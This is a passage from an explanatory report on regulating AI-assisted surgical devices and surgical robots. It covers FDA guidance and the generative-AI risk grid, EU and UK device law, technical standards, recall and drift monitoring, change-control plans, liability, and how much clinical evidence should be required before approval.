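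Regulators can also widen a device's permitted uses step by step. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a version of the da Vinci robot for nipple-sparing mastectomy. A campaign group has petitioned the agency to withdraw clearance for this use until long-term data show that cancer outcomes are no worse than with other surgery (Congress.wiki's *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675* (2026)). Surgeons steer this robot, so the dispute is not about AI, but a learned method could raise the same problem, because two instruments may handle tissue equally well yet lead to different outcomes for patients years later.

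Some lawyers think the FDA already asks too much of surgical robots. In *FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment*, Shapiro and Mullen (2021) objected that the agency was treating the robots almost like therapies responsible for long-term outcomes, though it had once cleared them as general tools. This objection is fair for a robot arm that moves as the surgeon directs, but weaker for software that influences where the surgeon cuts.

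### The 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what companies should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices (listed under 24 September in FDA's *CDRH New*, 2026). It seems to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the agency's device centre, according to the insurer Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026). The 50-page draft covers subjects including system stability and delay, control of instrument motion and position, the surgeon's view, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, 2026).

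The draft covers robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots and robots whose surgeon sits outside the operating room, although Medmarc notes that the FDA considers some of the recommendations relevant to them. A company developing a robot like SRT-H can therefore use the sections on delay and motion control, but the draft has no guidance on how to show that the robot recognises the right duct.

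Industry and patient groups asked the FDA to narrow the cybersecurity requirements in its guidance on robotic surgery devices, make the guidance consistent with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The device makers' association AdvaMed wants the guidance to be "more risk based and less prescriptive", according to a Targeted News Service headline. The Cure Coalition asked the FDA to define how a company can validate a non-animal test and show that it is equivalent, Targeted News Service also reports.

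The Cure Coalition's request is sensible, because without a definition neither companies nor reviewers know when a simulation is good enough. One workable standard would be to test the same robot in the simulator and in animals, and accept the simulator only for the kinds of failure it predicted correctly. Reviewers might, for example, accept it for collisions between instruments but not for bleeding.

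The FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (FDA, 2026) describes the workshop's purpose as gathering the views of manufacturers, clinicians and patients to help the agency weigh benefits and risks. The agenda included terminology, which matters because experts disagree about autonomy levels. In slides on device autonomy, the FDA defines autonomous devices as those that perform certain tasks or make decisions with little or no human intervention. This definition covers both an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose and a robot with some automatic assistance.

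The FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, but it still has no specific guidance for autonomous ones. Surgical robots and AI are both among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), though for robots this may only mean finishing the September draft. Another federal agency, ARPA-H, is providing up to $175.3 million over five years for microrobots and for autonomous robots to treat stroke.

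### Independence and consequence

The FDA's clearest recent explanation of how risk grows with autonomy is in a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026 about generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. The paper assesses each function of a device by how independently it acts and how severe the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under supervision, to acting alone.

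Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although both only provide information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without one.

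Most of the methods used during surgery are not generative, so the paper does not cover them, but the same two questions apply. Three of the methods described earlier could be placed as follows:

| Method | Independence of action | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure warning | Gives information, or directs action if it comes with a treatment plan | Usually limited, because the anaesthetist can correct the dose |
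| Go/no-go display | Directs action by marking where to dissect | Severe, because the surgeon may cut the main bile duct |
| Robot that clips and cuts the duct | Acts under supervision | Severe, for the same reason |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive, and by the same reasoning, a "for guidance only" label would not make the go/no-go display less directive.

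The grid has no axis for how much time a user has to decide. The paper does consider whether users can judge an output for themselves, and suggests that tools for patients may be riskier because patients are less able to do so. A surgeon is an expert but has only seconds to decide and relies on the same misleading image as the software. The display and the robot may therefore be closer in risk than their positions on the grid suggest.

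The paper also proposes testing a device roughly as medicine tests doctors, with laboratory benchmarks first and then up to five kinds of clinical confirmation, from recorded patient data to prospective studies. One of the five is shadow deployment, which surgical researchers call a silent trial. For systems that carry out several steps by themselves, the benchmarks would include human checkpoints before irreversible actions. A robot that waits with its scissors open until the surgeon confirms the anatomy would have such a checkpoint.

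The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it "does not represent draft or final guidance." It does not set out what evidence companies will need, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not matched regions of the grid to amounts of evidence or to device classes I to III. After a similar discussion paper in 2019, companies waited years for the main guidance documents.

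### Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU device law, which has applied since May 2021, classifies software partly by whether the decisions it informs could cause irreversible harm. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. On a plain reading, a go/no-go display belongs in class III, because a wrongly divided bile duct never fully recovers.

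Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, though the law allows exceptions. Manufacturers of devices in every class above the lowest also need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has appointed to assess devices. Many devices with certificates under the previous law can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, so some products in European operating rooms have not yet been assessed under the current law.

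The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. Manufacturers of these devices will also have to manage the quality of their training data, build in automatic logs, achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but these duties were not due to apply to devices until 2 August 2027, and EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. The European Commission has also proposed revising device law to move much software into lower classes and to stop the high-risk rules from applying directly to devices.

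The United Kingdom still uses device regulations from 2002, which follow older EU law, and Great Britain accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have had to monitor their products more closely after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days. The UK regulator set up a national commission in 2025 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

A surgical robot can be approved for sale in the UK without good evidence. In a consultation on five surgical robots, NICE, which advises the health service in England on what to use, listed the evidence on learning curves, use of resources, clinical impact and surgeons' opinions as limited or absent for every robot. In 2025 it recommended these and six orthopaedic robots for use while hospitals collect the missing evidence.

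### Which rules contain numbers

The relevant standards usually set no minimum accuracy for software that recognises anatomy, though a hospital might assume that a device which meets them all has reached one.

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for developing medical software. It requires a company to plan the work, write down what the software must do, test it, control versions and deal with faults. The amount of work depends on the harm a failure could cause, with class A for no injury, B for minor injury and C for serious injury or death. The go/no-go display would probably be in class C. Its developer could follow every step of the standard and still end up with a model that misses half the ducts, because the standard covers how a company builds software and leaves the company to set the required accuracy.

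IEC 80601-2-77 covers the safety of robotically assisted surgical equipment. It builds on IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment, which sets some numerical limits. For example, no more than 10 microamperes may normally leak through a part that touches the heart. But manufacturers mostly derive their own requirements for the precision of a robot's movements from their risk analysis.

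| Rule or standard | What it governs | Numerical limits |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) route | Equivalence to a predicate | None in general, but the predicate's results serve as a benchmark |
| EU device law and AI Act | Safety, clinical evidence, logs, human oversight | None for accuracy |
| ISO 14971 | The process of managing risk | None, since each company sets its own criteria |
| IEC 62304 | The process of developing software | None |
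| IEC 60601-1 with IEC 80601-2-77 | Electrical, thermal and mechanical safety | Yes for hazards such as leaking current, none for recognising anatomy |
| FDA special controls for certain glucose sensors | Accuracy of readings | Yes |

The last row shows that regulators can set accuracy limits, as the FDA did in 2018 for glucose sensors that can feed readings to an insulin pump. For readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre, the company must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 milligrams per decilitre of the true value. Because the limit applies to the lower end of the confidence interval, a company cannot pass with a good average from a few patients.

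A similar rule for surgical video might require 95% confidence that the software marks the main bile duct as safe to cut in fewer than 1% of operations. By the rule of three, a company could meet this requirement with about 300 consecutive operations without such an error. Errors are harder to identify than in glucose monitoring, because a blood sample can check a glucose reading, while surgeons looking at the same video sometimes disagree about what it shows. But a regulator could limit the rule to structures that experts had confirmed later in the operation.

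### Recalls and incident reports

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 AI devices on the FDA's list with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Devices without reported clinical validation tended to have more recalls.

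The 43% figure is partly due to the age of the devices, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that companies sold them too early. If recalls happened at a constant rate and every device had been on sale for exactly two years, half of all recalls would fall in the first year, even if new devices were no less reliable than old ones. Many of the 950 devices were only a few years old, so early recalls were bound to be common.

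A recall can also occur without harm to a patient or a fault in the learned model, for example because of a cable, a label or an ordinary programming error. Most of the devices came from radiology and cardiology, so the study gives no useful recall rate for surgical methods. Its finding about clinical validation is plausible, but the devices with and without validation may have differed in other ways, such as how widely hospitals used them.

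Incident reports can reveal faults sooner than recalls. US manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause such harm if it recurred. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but may choose whether to report malfunctions. The manufacturer may therefore never hear about a near miss in which a surgeon notices a wrong outline and disregards the outline.

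Investigators can use the FDA's incident database to see that the same fault has occurred at several hospitals and to identify which operations to examine, but as the TruDi case showed, they cannot use it to calculate an injury rate or establish a cause.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual change in a method's performance after release, for example because a hospital buys new cameras or begins to operate on sicker patients. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, as Linda Malek describes in *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The 2026 discussion paper lists three approaches: repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for statistical signs of change.

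Statistical signs are the easiest to monitor because nobody has to label any video. A hospital can track how often the software abstains, its confidence scores and how often surgeons switch it off. A sudden change in these measures is a good reason to investigate, but stability is only weak reassurance because models can assign higher confidence to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

Reviewing a sample of operations measures the error rate directly but is slow to detect an increase. Suppose that experts review 100 operations every three months, that the software normally makes a serious recognition error in 5% of operations, and that ten or more errors trigger an investigation. This rule would cause a false alarm about once in nine years. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the review would have a 55% chance of detecting the change in the first three months and an 80% chance within six.

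Detecting a problem by counting injuries takes much longer. By the earlier calculation, researchers would need about 5,800 patients in each group to detect a rise in the rate of bile duct injury from 0.4% to 0.8%. By then, about 23 additional patients would have been injured because of the software. Reviewers should look for wrong outputs and near misses instead.

It is also unclear who should do this work. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asked how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. A manufacturer can compare many hospitals, but only the hospital has the video and knows the patient's outcome.

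### Pre-agreed update plans

When monitoring reveals a problem, the company will want to retrain the model. A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new 510(k), which discourages frequent improvements. SAGES, the American society of endoscopic surgeons, notes that regulators designed the existing classes for devices with fixed functions.

A predetermined change control plan lets a company make changes that the FDA has agreed to in advance without a new submission. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods and pass marks for testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Each update must stay within the plan and pass the tests before release. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress gave it explicit authority. The AI Act will similarly exempt changes from a new assessment if the manufacturer specified them at the start.

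A plan for the go/no-go display might allow retraining on videos from new hospitals. To be safe, the plan would need to set a pass mark for the worst hospital and for difficult anatomy. It should also require comparing each update with both the original version and the latest one, to prevent the gradual decline described above. The company would also need fresh test videos from time to time, because if it tests 20 candidate models on the same 300 operations and releases the best, that model's score will partly reflect luck.

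A plan offers less protection when a surgical product relies on an outside developer's general-purpose model, because that developer may change the model without the device maker's knowledge. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible solutions. During surgery, the simplest control is to run a fixed copy of the model inside the hospital.

### Who pays when a patient is injured

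In the United States, the route to market affects whether an injured patient can sue the manufacturer. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the safety of a device with premarket approval, the harder route, because the FDA has examined that device in detail. The Court had ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that 510(k) clearance gives no such general protection. Makers of most surgical AI do not have the protection that comes with premarket approval.

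Patients who can sue must still show that a defect caused the injury, which is difficult without a record of what the software displayed. The surgeon may also be liable, either for following a wrong output or for ignoring a correct one. Courts have little precedent for either case. Responsibilities are unclear even for robots that surgeons steer. *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025), a report by the Royal College of Surgeons of England, finds no clear and comprehensive description of the duties of hospitals, surgeons, robot companies and regulators.

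The EU is making claims against manufacturers easier. Its new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless, including a defect caused by an update it controls. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, provided the patient shows this is likely. Good logs would then help both patients and careful manufacturers.

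### Stricter evidence or earlier access

The Hypotension Prediction Index illustrates the case for stricter clinical evidence. The FDA authorised it seven years before its largest trial, which found no clear benefit for patients. A similar delay for a method that guides irreversible cuts could leave many patients with permanent injuries. Once a product is on sale, its maker also has less reason to pay for a trial that might show it does not work.

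Trial size is a practical argument for lighter requirements before approval. A trial would need about 23,400 patients to show that bile duct injuries had halved. If 50 hospitals each removed 300 gallbladders a year and enrolled every patient, recruitment would take about a year and a half, and by then the company might have replaced the model. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, argues that such studies test one version of a model in one population and can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. It wants the FDA to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for continuous monitoring, and the discussion paper asks whether the agency should.

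The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). In 2025, device makers objected that another FDA draft on AI treated simple and complex systems alike (Eglovitch, *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, 2025). That objection is reasonable, since software that names the current step of an operation does not need the same evidence as a robot that cuts tissue.

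Accepting less evidence before approval in exchange for monitoring afterward works when someone can notice an error and then correct it. This suits blood pressure warnings and software that coaches surgeons between operations. If a display that guides a cut is wrong, monitoring can protect later patients but not the first ones injured.

Regulators have options between requiring a trial of 23,400 patients and requiring no trial. For a go/no-go display, they could require the tests in the previous section, up to a randomised trial that measures what surgeons do. They could then limit sales to hospitals that log every use and report injuries to a registry, and let the authorisation lapse if the company does not deliver the results. The special controls for Virtual Incision's robot already require clinical testing both before and after marketing. A robot that cuts on its own should meet the same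 conditions and also need a surgeon's approval before each cut, at least until the registry contains enough operations to show how often the robot is wrong.
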